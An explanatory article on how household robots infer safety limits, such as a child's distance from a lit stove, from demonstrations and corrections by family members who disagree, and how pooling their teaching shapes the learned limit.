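# When household members teach a robot different safety limits

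## How a robot learns safety limits at home, and why its teachers differ

A household robot does domestic work, such as cleaning or cooking, in a private home. Its maker can program some of this work in advance, but homes differ in layout and habits, so researchers also build robots that learn from the people they live with. These people show the robot how they do a task and step in when it does something they dislike. The robot can then learn what it must not do as well as what it should do, for example how near a child may come to a lit stove. People in the same home may teach it different limits.

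In September 2026 the American company Figure tested humanoid robots in 30 rented homes that were new to the robots. They fully completed their chores (tidying a living room, making a bed, folding towels) in 56% of trials, with any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to the Chinese news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (腾讯科技, 2026). The start-up Tau Robotics was offering humanoid cleaning in San Francisco for $30 an hour, with a person operating each robot from a central location, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). Another company, 1X, had its Neo robot in production and planned the first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026, heise online reported in *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

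### One household, three teachers

In a hypothetical household with a four-year-old and a robot that cooks, the robot must turn off the lit burner and call an adult if the child comes too close to it. Everyone in the house accepts this rule, but they disagree about what distance counts as too close.

| Teacher | Situation | Burner goes off when the child is nearer than |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the mother | any | 1.0 m |
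| Ben, the father | any | 0.5 m |
| Rosa, the grandmother | Rosa is holding the child's hand | 0.2 m |
| Rosa, the grandmother | otherwise | 0.8 m |

When the child is 0.7 m away and nobody is holding the child's hand, Ana and Rosa would turn the burner off, but Ben would keep stirring. When the child is 0.3 m away and is holding Rosa's hand, Ana and Ben would stop, but Rosa would see no reason to. The three therefore can't be ranked from strict to lax, because Rosa is stricter than Ben in the first situation and more permissive in the second.

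All three hold the same constraint, "never leave the burner on while the child is nearer than *d*". A constraint is a condition the robot must never break, whatever it would gain. The number *d* is the limit, and people can differ on it.

### Demonstrations and corrections

The robot has two sources of evidence about *d*. One is the demonstration, a recorded run of a task that the person giving it found acceptable. Ana might cook while the robot's cameras record, or take hold of its arm and move it through the task. Either way, she is a demonstrator, someone whose actions the robot learns from. If Ben stirs a sauce while the child stands 0.7 m away, the recording is evidence that Ben permits a distance of 0.7 m.

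The other source of limits is correction. Somebody marks a behaviour as out of bounds by stopping the robot, redirecting it or forbidding what it is doing. A correction tightens a limit when it forbids more than before, and loosens it when it permits more, for example by withdrawing an earlier ban. Suppose the robot's limit is 0.8 m from the child. Ana tightens it if she shouts "off!" when the child is 0.9 m away, and Ben loosens it if he tells the robot to carry on at 0.7 m.

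Only people who can operate the system can give demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives this restriction as a reason for research on learning from interventions as well. Rosa may never want to steer a robot arm, but she can say stop. A single correction provides little evidence, though. Ana's shout at 0.9 m doesn't show whether 1.0 m or 1.5 m would also have bothered her.

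### Why a limit is not just a penalty

Many learning robots choose their actions by reward, a score that designers attach to outcomes. Rewards are a problem for safety because a large enough reward can outweigh a safety penalty. Suppose dinner on time earns 10 points, and leaving the burner on with the child inside the limit subtracts 4. The robot keeps cooking, because that scores 6 and abandoning dinner scores 0. A penalty of 20 would make it stop, but not if someone later valued a holiday meal at 30. A constraint forbids leaving the burner on with the child inside the limit, however many points the meal earns.

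The technical literature uses the word "constraint" more loosely than that. In the standard formulation that Liu and colleagues set out, every action in every situation carries a cost as well as a reward, and the robot solves this problem:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ ε

The threshold ε determines how strictly the robot must follow the rule. Suppose a dinner has a cost of 1 if the burner stays on with the child inside the limit, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the robot can satisfy the formula while breaking the rule at one dinner in a hundred, because the formula restricts only the average cost. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint. With ε = 0, the robot satisfies the formula only if it never breaks the rule, because costs are never negative and a good evening cannot cancel a bad one. This is a hard constraint, the only kind that fits the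 word "never". Someone judging a robot whose maker advertises "safety constraints" would do well to ask for the value of ε.

The mathematics gives some support to the objection that a constraint is still a penalty. Liu and colleagues show that one can turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by scoring each action as its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the weight given to violations. A designer who works with rewards alone has to guess this weight beforehand, as with the 4 and the 20 above, whereas one who works with a constraint fixes ε and lets the algorithm search for a λ that keeps the expected cost within it. If dinner becomes more valuable, the algorithm raises λ to match.

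### Reading a limit off behaviour

Asking Ana for her number is sometimes enough, but many people have never put a figure on their limits. Liu and colleagues also point out that constraints are hard to write down mathematically when they shift with time and context or depend on a person's own experience. Inverse constraint learning instead infers constraints from behaviour, by working out what a person with a known aim could have done but did not.

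Ana's goal is to get dinner on the table. Continuing to fry when the child was 0.9 m away would have served that goal, but she turned the burner off. The goal does not explain her choice, so the learning program attributes it to a constraint.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a grid of squares on which an expert takes a roundabout route from a start to a goal. The program begins with no constraints and plans the shortest path, straight across. The expert never entered part of that path, so the program marks that part as forbidden and plans again. It repeats these steps, marking any other areas on its path that the expert avoided, until its path matches the expert's. In the kitchen, the robot's first plan never turns the burner off for anybody. Ana's recordings contain no frying with the child nearer than 1.0 m, so the program forbids that combination, and the next plan is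 closer to what she does.

The simpler alternative is to copy her, by training the robot to map each situation directly to the action she took in it. Liu and colleagues give two reasons against this. Small prediction errors can carry the robot into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger errors. The copied behaviour also transfers badly to surroundings that work differently. A limit transfers more easily, so one that holds for soup on the old stove has a fair chance of holding for pasta on a new one.

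One weakness of the method is that different combinations of aims and constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well. Ana may have turned the burner off at 0.9 m because the sauce was done, rather than to enforce a safety limit. Most of the algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is known and inferring only the constraints. That assumption is harmless in a laboratory grid, but it is a strong one to make about a tired parent at home.

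A related difficulty arises when the data leave out context. Liu and colleagues give the example of a driver merging on a highway. A small gap between cars is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but dangerous at speed in bad weather. If the data included the gaps but not the weather, the driver would appear to have no steady limit. Rosa's recordings would seem just as erratic if the program logged the child's distance but not whether the child's hand was being held.

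The field has also concentrated on learning from one teacher. Of the 18 key methods that Liu and colleagues tabulate, 14 deal with a single agent. Training such a method on a whole family's recordings produces a pooled learner, which treats all the demonstrators' data as if it came from one person. A pooled learner can settle on a distance that suits only the most permissive demonstrator, or nobody.

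### The shield

A robot that has learned a limit may still break it, so a checking layer called a shield sits beneath the planner, the software that decides what the robot does next. Many times a second, the planner proposes an action, such as continuing to stir with the flame on medium. Before the command reaches the motors, the shield predicts the result and compares it with the constraints. It lets acceptable actions through unchanged. If an action would leave the burner on with the child inside the limit, the shield blocks it and substitutes a safe one, in this case turning off the burner and calling an adult. Engineers like this design because the shield can be small enough to test properly, even if the planner is a huge neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

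A shield's protection depends on the limit it is given. If the limit is 0.5 m, the shield will let the burner run when the child is 0.6 m away, even though Ana considers that too close. The shield also relies on measured distances, so if the cameras misjudge distance by up to 10 cm, a 0.5 m limit could in practice be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 m.

The shield doesn't control the child either. A four-year-old walking at, say, one metre a second covers Ana's distance in one second and Ben's in half a second. A pan of oil stays hot long after the flame has gone out, so the robot also has to call an adult.

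### Do carers in one home really differ?

Ana, Ben and Rosa are made up, and research on real carers supports them less neatly than one might expect. In the study closest to the question, Morrongiello, Walpole and McArthur compared mothers and fathers on how they supervised their child and on the child's history of injuries. The two groups scored similarly on supervision, but only mothers' scores predicted how often the child had minor injuries and injuries that needed medical attention. Morrongiello and colleagues suggest that this may be because mothers spend more time with their children.

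This counts against any built-in assumption that mothers are strict and fathers lax. It is much weaker evidence about whether a given couple agrees. Suppose that in one couple the mother sets the limit at 1.0 m and the father at 0.5 m, and in another couple it is the reverse. Mothers and fathers then have the same average, 0.75 m, but each couple disagrees by half a metre. A robot used by one couple has to work with that couple's limits, so its builder needs to know the gap between them and cannot work it out from similar group scores.

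These studies may also not measure how parents actually behave, because the parents were reporting on themselves. Petrass, Blitvich and Finch (2011) warn in *Self-Reported Supervisory Behavior and Belief* that people underreport behaviour that others disapprove of and overreport behaviour that others approve of. They add that few studies of supervision and injury have checked the reports against what parents do. Demonstrations have the advantage of recording what parents do, although a parent who knows that the robot is recording may well behave better than usual.

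Differences between homes are better documented. In interviews for *Approaches used by parents to keep their children safe at home*, some parents of under-fives claimed to watch their children "like a hawk", while others kept half an eye on them and checked when they suddenly went quiet. Parents said that tasks such as cooking got in the way of supervision. Attitudes to risk vary too. Of the 370 mothers surveyed for *Home injury prevention attitude and performance*, 66.9% regarded minor injuries at home as normal.

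Some of this is principle rather than neglect. *Understanding Parental Perceptions of Content-Specific Barriers to Preventing Unintentional Injuries* reports a survey of 600 parents, 82% of whom agreed they were concerned about their child being injured. Among those with stairs but no stair gate, one explanation was "Sometimes it's necessary to learn about injury risks". Ben could say the same about his half metre. If parents in general disagree this much, many couples probably do too, but that is an inference, and people may pick partners who worry about the same things.

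There is even less evidence on grandparents. In *Is Age Just a Number?*, Lopez, Scott and Nadorff (2021) suggest that grandparents may differ from parents because they grew up with other ideas of a parent's role, and because ageing may affect how well they monitor a child and respond. They also cite earlier work which found grandparents more likely than parents to enforce discipline, so it is unclear whether to expect Rosa's limit to be stricter or looser than a parent's. Their participants, unlike Rosa, were raising their grandchildren themselves. *Child injuries in Lebanon* links injuries to mothers working outside the home and suggests that the substitute carers, usually grandparents or domestic workers, may be a reason, but the study collected no details of who was supervising. Studies comparing a parent and a grandparent looking after the same child in the same home seem to be very scarce.

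The most direct evidence of disagreement within a family over a robot's rules concerns privacy. In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) ran museum workshops where parents and children considered what a home robot called Haru should be free to do, such as telling a child's parents that she ate an extra cookie. In the six families they analysed, parents and children differed in how comfortable they were with what the robot collected and shared. Parents often went along with the child on matters such as homework or tidying up toys. When the two could not agree, they made up a third answer instead of choosing yes or no. The sample is tiny, and disagreements about reporting a cookie may not resemble disagreements about a hot burner. Still, households may need more than two settings for a robot's rules.

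Designers of existing home devices also encounter this variety. Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026), in *From Rights to Rites*, interviewed 33 practitioners working on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and found that cultural variation made universal rules brittle. The practitioners were mostly discussing courtesy and intrusion, where the right behaviour depends on the family. Hot oil burns a child equally badly in every culture, so the finding applies only partly to stoves.

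Builders can sensibly assume that disagreement within a home is likely enough to plan for. They can also assume that they can't predict how much people will disagree, or who will be stricter, from who is the mother and who is the grandmother, so the robot has to learn this in each home.

### The official distance

The US National Fire Protection Association's (NFPA) *Cooking Safety* recommends a "kid-free zone" of at least 3 feet (0.91 m) around the stove. Its *Cooking Safety Colouring Sheet* (2023) rounds this up to 1 metre. State and city agencies repeat the recommendation, including New Mexico DHSEM in its own *Cooking Safety* and the New York City fire department (FDNY).

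Ana's limit meets this standard, even on the rounded figure. Rosa's ordinary 0.8 m falls 11 cm short of 3 feet, and Ben's falls 41 cm short. Rosa's 0.2 m is harder to judge. A child-free zone seems to exclude even a child whose hand someone is holding, and FDNY adds that one should never carry or hold a child while cooking. But that advice is for the cook, and here the robot is cooking while Rosa only has to hold on to the child. FDNY probably did not have this situation in mind.

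The official distance defines the zone a child should stay out of, while the robot's limit sets how close a child can get before the robot reacts. A robot set to exactly 3 feet would act only once the child was already inside the zone. Even Ana's limit of 1.0 m leaves only 9 cm to spare, which a child walking at one metre a second crosses in less than a tenth of a second.

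## What happens when everyone's teaching is pooled

A builder who saves every run to one folder and trains a standard method on it gets a pooled learner, even without intending to. The safety limit it learns depends on whether the folder holds demonstrations, corrections or both, and one can work out the simple cases by hand.

### How a learner scores a ban

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced a way to rank possible constraints by how probable the recordings would be if the demonstrator were obeying each one. The constraint that makes the recordings most probable ranks first.

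This calculation needs a model of how people behave. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, in which people lean towards rewarding courses of action but otherwise behave as randomly as possible. Let ξ be a run, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in one recording, and let C be the set of things the constraint forbids. Then

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C), if ξ contains nothing that C forbids

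P(ξ | C) = 0, if it does

R(ξ) is the run's total reward. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every run that C permits, and dividing by Z(C) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of the folder is the product of its runs' probabilities.

The recordings and rewards are fixed, so C affects this product in only two ways. Forbidding rewarding alternatives makes Z(C) smaller, which raises the probability of the recorded runs. Forbidding anything that appears in a recording makes the product zero. The best C therefore forbids as much rewarding behaviour as possible while still allowing everything that anyone did in the recordings.

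For example, when the child is between 0.5 and 1.0 m from the stove and nobody is holding the child's hand, continuing to cook might have a reward of 2 and turning the burner off a reward of 0. Without a ban, the model gives continuing to cook a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and turning the burner off 12%. If continuing to cook is banned, turning the burner off has a probability of 100%.

| Recordings in this band | Likelihood without a ban | Likelihood with a ban | Result |
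|---|---|---|---|
| Ana turns the burner off 4 times | 0.0002 | 1 | ban |
| The same, and Ben cooks on once | 0.00018 | 0 | no ban |

Ana's four recordings make the ban about 5,000 times as likely as no ban, but one recording from Ben then rules it out. Four hundred more from Ana would not bring it back, because the probability of the ban would stay at zero while the probability of no ban would stay above zero. Scobee and Sastry write that every demonstration must respect a constraint for the method to learn it, and that otherwise the method may learn a less restrictive one.

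The same formula can also forbid far too much. With no restriction on C, the best answer is to ban everything missing from the recordings. If the child never stood between 1.0 and 1.4 m away while someone was cooking, the learner bans cooking at those distances too. To limit this, Scobee and Sastry add bans one at a time, starting with the one that rules out the most probable behaviour, and stop when the next ban would barely improve the fit. They tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly banned the obstacle's location, but also banned three patches of free floor. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later extended the approach from grids to continuous movement.

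### Demonstrations alone: the most lenient person sets the limit

When the limit is a distance, the rule sets the pooled limit to the shortest distance at which anybody left the burner on. Ana's recordings go down to 1.0 m, Ben's to 0.5 m and Rosa's to 0.2 m, so the robot learns a limit of 0.2 m.

A limit of 0.2 m is looser than anyone in the family wants for a child standing alone. Rosa accepts it only while holding the child's hand, but a program that doesn't log hand-holding applies it even when nobody is. Ben, the most permissive of the three when the child is alone, would have turned the burner off at 0.5 m. Logging hand-holding would help, but the learner would still take the most lenient person's limit in each situation, which is Rosa's 0.2 m with the hand held and Ben's 0.5 m without.

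The minimum distance can fall but never rise as people join the pool. If an uncle visits for a weekend and fries an egg with the child 0.15 m away, 0.15 m becomes the limit for everybody. A lapse can lower the limit too, as when Ana is on the phone one evening and does not notice that the child is 0.6 m from the stove. She would not call that distance acceptable, so strictly the recording isn't a demonstration, but somebody has to find it and delete it. With this kind of learner, more data can only make the robot more permissive, even if the builder collected it to improve safety.

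### Corrections alone: the strictest person sets it

Now suppose the robot learns only from being stopped. Ana stops it when the child is 0.9 m away, and Ben stops it at 0.4 m. If the learner assumes that nearer is never safer, Ana's stop rules out every distance up to 0.9 m, including all those that Ben's stop rules out. The pooled limit is now the larger of the two distances, Ana's 0.9 m.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a learner of this general kind. It keeps a set of the constraints that could still be right, and each human correction removes the ones it rules out. In the kitchen, the set might start as every limit from 0 to 2 m. Ana's stop leaves the limits above 0.9 m. Ben's stop at 0.4 m rules out only limits that have already been removed, so repeating it would never change what the robot has learned.

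The same family, with the same opinions, gets a limit of 0.2 m if it teaches by demonstration and at least 0.9 m if it teaches by stopping the robot. A household might well decide to follow its strictest member near a hot stove, but here the builder's choice of interface has made a decision that the family probably thinks is its own to make. A maximum is also as sensitive to accidents as a minimum. If Ana once shouts "stop" at 1.5 m because the sauce is burning, the learner extends the ban to 1.5 m.

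### Both together: no limit fits

Robots in real homes will probably receive both kinds of teaching. Ben's demonstration at 0.5 m requires a limit of 0.5 m or less, while Ana's stop at 0.9 m requires a limit above 0.9 m. No limit satisfies both, so every candidate constraint has a likelihood of zero.

This kind of failure is useful if the software reports it. The method in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* can detect that its learning has failed because its assumptions do not match the person's corrections. In a family kitchen, if no candidate limit fits all the corrections, the builder can conclude that the family taught more than one limit, that they taught one limit that changes with circumstances, or that somebody made a mistake.

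Some learning programs can fit everyone's teaching perfectly, which hides the contradiction. A program that treats each 10 cm band separately can forbid cooking at 0.9 m, where Ana stopped the robot, and allow it at 0.5 m, where Ben demonstrated it. The resulting robot turns the burner off as the child approaches and may light it again once the child is closer. A flexible neural network could learn something similar. Building in the assumption that a closer child is never safer prevents this, and the disagreement then shows up as an error.

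### Noise-tolerant learners: whoever teaches most sets the rule

A robot that halts whenever its data conflict would not be much use, so many learners allow for some error in what people do. The simplest version counts. Suppose that, with the child between 0.5 and 1.0 m away, Ben cooked on 12 times and Ana stopped 4 times. If *p* is the chance that cooking on is allowed, the likelihood of those 16 events is

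p¹² × (1 − p)⁴

which is highest at p = 12/16, or 75%. A robot that continues whenever *p* is above one half will keep the burner on. If Ana had stopped 12 times and Ben had cooked on 4 times, the estimate would be 25% and the robot would turn the burner off. Neither parent's view is any different in the second case. Only the number of evenings each spent at the stove has changed.

The pooled estimate is that continuing to cook is 75% allowed, but the figure is 0% for Ana and 100% for Ben. The estimate reflects how they share the cooking, so more data would make the robot surer of it without bringing it closer to either person's view. The standard error is about 11 percentage points after 16 events and about 3 after 160.

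More elaborate methods can reach the same figure. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning soft constraints, which need to hold only on average. Suppose that each dinner in which the burner stays on inside the band has a cost of *c*, and that the average cost per dinner must not exceed β. The 16 dinners have an average cost of 0.75*c*. The method makes the alternatives the robot would otherwise choose as costly as it can while keeping the demonstrators' average within β, so *c* rises to β/0.75. A robot that leaves the burner on in a share *q* of such dinners then has an average cost of *q*β/0.75, which stays within β as long as *q* is no more than 0.75, so the robot may leave the burner on at three dinners out of four.

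Averaging is the right way to handle real noise. Gaurav and colleagues want to cope with faulty sensor readings and with demonstrators who occasionally break their own rules. If one person had produced all 16 events, the four odd ones might well be slips. But the count would also be 12 to 4 if those four were a second person's considered objections, and pooling would then treat that person's view as measurement error.

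In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) also move away from absolute bans. Their algorithm scores each action on its expected reward and the safety of the situation, trading caution against high-reward runs that may include unsafe steps. That trade-off adds to a family's problem, because Ana and Ben may disagree about how much caution to give up for a good dinner.

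The person who teaches the robot most may be whoever cooks most often or is most comfortable with it, and the family may trust someone else's judgement more. Rosa, who can say stop but never steers the arm, may supply very few events of any kind.

### Three methods that assume a shared constraint

Three influential methods show the benefits and drawbacks of pooling demonstrations. All three assume that every demonstrator obeys the same constraint, which is reasonable for walls and trees because they are in the same place for everyone.

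Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason from the cheaper paths that a demonstrator passed up. Their method needs to know what each path costs, in distance or time for example, and how the robot or vehicle can move. If a demonstration is the cheapest safe way to do a task, every cheaper way must be unsafe somewhere. The method divides the space into cells, samples cheaper paths, and gives an integer program (a solver for problems with whole-number unknowns) two conditions:

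- every cell on a demonstrated path is safe;
- every cheaper path contains at least one unsafe cell.

The second condition can rule out many of the unsafe sets that the first leaves possible. A grid of 5 by 5 cells has 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 33.5 million. In one example, four demonstrations narrowed these to 256 with the first condition alone and to 3 with both.

When limits differ, the two conditions can conflict. Suppose Ana turns the burner off when the child is 0.9 m away, and the child comes no closer than 0.7 m. The more efficient path, frying throughout, would have crossed only distances between 0.9 and 0.7 m. Ben's recordings mark all of those as safe, so the program has no solution. If the child had instead come as close as 0.1 m, the more efficient path would also have crossed distances below 0.2 m, which appear in nobody's recordings. The program would put the unsafe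 cell there, so Ana's recording would count as evidence for a limit of 0.2 m even though she turned the burner off at 0.9 m.

Contradictory data also breaks the test for cells that are certainly unsafe. Chou and colleagues mark a cell as safe and look for a solution, and if there is none, the cell must be unsafe. With contradictory data there is never a solution, so the test would label every cell outside the recordings "guaranteed" unsafe. A builder should first check that the original program has a solution.

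Allowing for imperfect demonstrators can bring back the lenient result. Suppose Ana's interrupted dinner took 40 minutes and an uninterrupted one takes 30. If the builder assumes that people may take up to 50% longer than the best safe plan, the method treats only plans shorter than 40/1.5, or about 27 minutes, as certainly unsafe. The 30-minute dinner is longer than that, so Ana's extra 10 minutes could be inefficiency, and the robot learns nothing from her caution.

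*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each demonstrator's behaviour by the average values of measured features, such as speed or distance to other cars. These averages define a point for each demonstrator, and the robot may use any behaviour whose averages lie in the convex hull of the points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The method does not require knowing how each path is scored.

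If each safety cost is a weighted sum of the features, then the cost of a mixture of behaviours is the average of their costs. An average of numbers below a threshold is also below it, so if all the demonstrators are safe, everything in the hull is safe too. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. In their grid experiments, the method always produced safe behaviour, and none of the alternatives that inferred rewards instead of constraints did. It also stayed safe in a driving simulation, where it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When it failed to find a workable plan inside the hull, the car waited at the junction.

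The guarantee depends on all the demonstrators being safe by the same standard. Suppose the feature is the number of seconds per dinner that the burner is on with the child within 1.0 m, and that Ana's average is 0 and Ben's is 60. The hull is then every value from 0 to 60, so the robot may choose 30 or even 60, although anything above 0 is a violation by Ana's standard. The argument about averages still holds, but it now implies only that the robot will be no worse than the most lenient demonstrator.

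*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest reason for pooling. Its opening example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Demonstrations of a single task cover only a small part of what is safe, and a learner that sees nothing else tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Demonstrations of other tasks show more of what is safe, so the learner wrongly forbids less.

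After each round of planning for all the tasks, Kim and colleagues' method picks the single constraint that best separates the planned behaviour from the demonstrated behaviour, on average over the tasks. They tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to cross a maze to ten different goals. When trained on one task, the method inferred walls that weren't there and would have blocked more than half of the tasks, but when trained on all ten together, it recovered approximately the real maze. They also tried learning ten constraints separately and combining them, either by averaging or by taking the strictest value at each point, but neither approach gave a reasonable map.

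The demonstrators in that experiment were programs trained on the same maze, and the paper assumes that safety constraints are the same across tasks. In a household, this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. If Ben always makes the pasta and Ana always makes the soup, pooling the tasks also pools two people's safety limits. Before training begins, the method discards every candidate constraint that any task's demonstrator breaks. It would discard a rule against frying with the child inside 1.0 m, because Ben breaks that rule when he makes pasta.

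Pooling therefore removes Ana's real ban by the same mechanism that removes false ones. When a second recording enters a forbidden area, the learner reclassifies the area as safe. That is usually correct with one demonstrator, or several who agree, but with Ana and Ben it may only mean that a different person was cooking. A builder can keep most of the benefit by varying the tasks each person demonstrates, so that Ana makes both soup and pasta, rather than relying on other people's recordings to fill the gaps in hers. The failed attempts to combine ten separate constraints suggest that splitting the data by person without varying the tasks would leave each person with false bans.

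Even with full cooperation, the robot would rarely learn the constraint exactly. Kim and colleagues' condition for exact learning requires as many distinct, reward-optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of situation and action, which means 40 for a toy kitchen with 20 distance bands and two actions. They call exact learning too strong a goal. Their weaker result is that, with enough randomly drawn tasks, the robot will be about as safe as the demonstrators on average over new tasks.

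### What later work changed

Later research has relaxed many assumptions, but most of it still assumes a shared constraint. The survey by Liu and colleagues classes four methods as dealing with multiple agents, including those of Lindner and Kim, so a builder can't take that label to mean that a method handles different limits. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes the need to know in advance how the robot moves. Its method learns this from the safe demonstrations and uses it to generate the more rewarding runs that the demonstrator avoided, but it still looks for one constraint that all the demonstrations satisfy.

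Two other developments could give a pooled limit more influence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the learner choose the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. In a family, the demonstration would depend on who was in the kitchen when the robot requested it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim's multi-task learner to train a safety filter, which is a kind of shield. The layer meant to catch the planner's mistakes would then enforce a limit that suits only the most lenient teacher.

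Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) come closer to the household's problem in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, because they expect demonstrators to want different things. Their method sorts unlabelled recordings into groups with different preferences while learning one set of bans for everybody. The researchers compared a version with two groups against one that pooled everyone, in a grid world where some demonstrators preferred grass, others preferred rocks and none could enter water. Over 50 repetitions, the score for finding the forbidden cells was 0.89 with everyone pooled and 0.91 with two groups, where 1 is perfect, and scores varied far more than that from one repetition to the next. Pooling people with different preferences seems to do little harm when they share the same constraint.

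Pooling would do more harm to Ana. Shah and colleagues' method can ban only what no demonstrator did, so Ben's recordings again rule out her limit. If the program puts Ana in a group of her own, it can model her behaviour only as a strong dislike of cooking near the child, which is a penalty that a sufficiently valuable dinner outweighs.

Pooling people's teaching can be complicated even when everyone agrees on the rule. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of learning generally recovers the set of states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure, which is larger than the set of failures itself. For someone driving through a forest, the larger set includes hitting a tree and every combination of position and speed that makes a crash inevitable. Its size depends on how quickly the demonstrator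 can react.

Suppose the whole family agrees only that the burner must be off before the child reaches it. If the child walks at one metre a second, someone who can turn the knob in 0.3 seconds can safely wait until the child is 0.3 m away, while someone who needs 0.8 seconds has to act at 0.8 m. Their recordings would show different limits although they hold the same rule, and a robot trained on the pooled recordings would adopt the faster person's 0.3 m. If the robot needs 0.8 seconds to detect the child and turn off the burner, it will be half a second too late.

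## Telling real disagreement from a difference in circumstances

Reaction time is only one reason people with the same rule leave different recordings. A builder who overlooks the other reasons may give Ana and Rosa separate rules even though they agree. The robot would then learn each rule from only part of the data. It would also behave differently near a hot stove depending on whom it is cooking for, when it should be checking something else, such as whether anyone has hold of the child.

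### Other reasons why recordings differ

| Explanation | Example at the stove |
|---|---|
| Different circumstances | Ana usually cooks alone with the child. Rosa usually cooks when somebody can hold the child's hand. |
| A slip | The child comes near, and Ben turns off the back burner when he meant the front one. |
| Lack of skill | Ben is new to steering the robot's arm. He starts towards the knob when the child is 0.9 m away and reaches it when the child is 0.4 m away. |
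| A task that never brought the child near | All of Ben's recordings come from weekday mornings, when the child is at nursery. |
| Data credited to the wrong person | Rosa starts a recording and Ben takes over halfway, but the robot saves all of it under her name. |

Beginners' recordings contain many odd movements, and some are deliberate tests. For *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), 40 non-experts each guided a robot to pour toppings onto ice cream, and 34 succeeded. Some made operating errors, but 14 shook the jar slightly to test the robot's grip, and 17 poured out a few toppings first to check that the jar was in the right place. A cook who switches a burner off and on to test the knob could likewise be mistaken for someone enforcing a safe distance.

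Software that estimates skill may mistake disagreement for incompetence. The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) gives each demonstrator an unknown expertise level between 0 and 1. It assumes that the best behaviour is the same for everyone and that people differ only in how consistently they produce it. If Ana and Ben hold different limits, the method is likely to rate one of them as less expert.

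Missing experience is harder to detect, because the recordings look perfectly normal. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. If the distance to the laptop varies from run to run, the person may not care about it, may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright, or may have had little chance to show any care. In their model, the probability of a run is proportional to

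exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is a measured feature such as distance, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how much attention the person paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product βθ affects the probability, so a person who cares but paid no attention produces the same data as one who doesn't care. More recordings of the same kind won't separate the two. In the kitchen there is a further possibility, which is that the distance varies with something the robot didn't log.

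If the child never came near the stove in the existing recordings, the builder needs a new recording that covers that situation. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a method that can be used to request one, but a four-year-old should not be sent towards a lit stove to collect it. The builder could use a doll and a cold burner instead, or the robot could ask the household members about their limits.

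### Ana and Rosa compared

Suppose the household is the same except that Ana now also relaxes when somebody is holding the child's hand. The robot has no information about this. It has logged 29 occasions when the child came within 0.8 m of a lit burner, and the table shows how many times cooking continued.

| In charge of the stove | Nobody holding the child's hand | Somebody holding it | Total |
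|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 13 |
| Rosa | 1 of 6 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 16 |
| Both | 1 of 14 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 29 |

Cooking continued 87% of the time when somebody was holding the child's hand and 7% of the time when nobody was. That is a much sharper split than the one between Ana and Rosa, under whom cooking continued 31% and 63% of the time. Somebody was holding the child's hand on only 5 of Ana's 13 occasions but on 10 of Rosa's 16, so the gap between their totals may reflect different circumstances rather than a disagreement.

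A Bayes factor puts a number on this comparison. It is the probability of the data under one explanation divided by their probability under another. Each explanation here divides the 29 occasions into two groups and gives each group its own unknown rate of continuing, *p*. With a uniform prior, meaning that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of a particular series of *n* occasions with *k* continuations is

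∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the rates depend on the person:

- Ana, 4 of 13: 1 / (14 × 715) = 1 / 10,010
- Rosa, 10 of 16: 1 / (17 × 8,008) = 1 / 136,136
- multiplied together: about 1 / 1,363,000,000

If they depend on the circumstance:

- hand not held, 1 of 14: 1 / (15 × 14) = 1 / 210
- hand held, 13 of 15: 1 / (16 × 105) = 1 / 1,680
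- multiplied together: 1 / 352,800

Dividing the second product by the first gives about 3,860. Even a builder who at first thought personal disagreement ten times as likely as a difference in circumstances would end up with odds of about 386 to 1 in favour of circumstances. One conditional rule can therefore replace the two personal rules: turn the burner off when the child is within 0.8 m, unless somebody is holding the child's hand.

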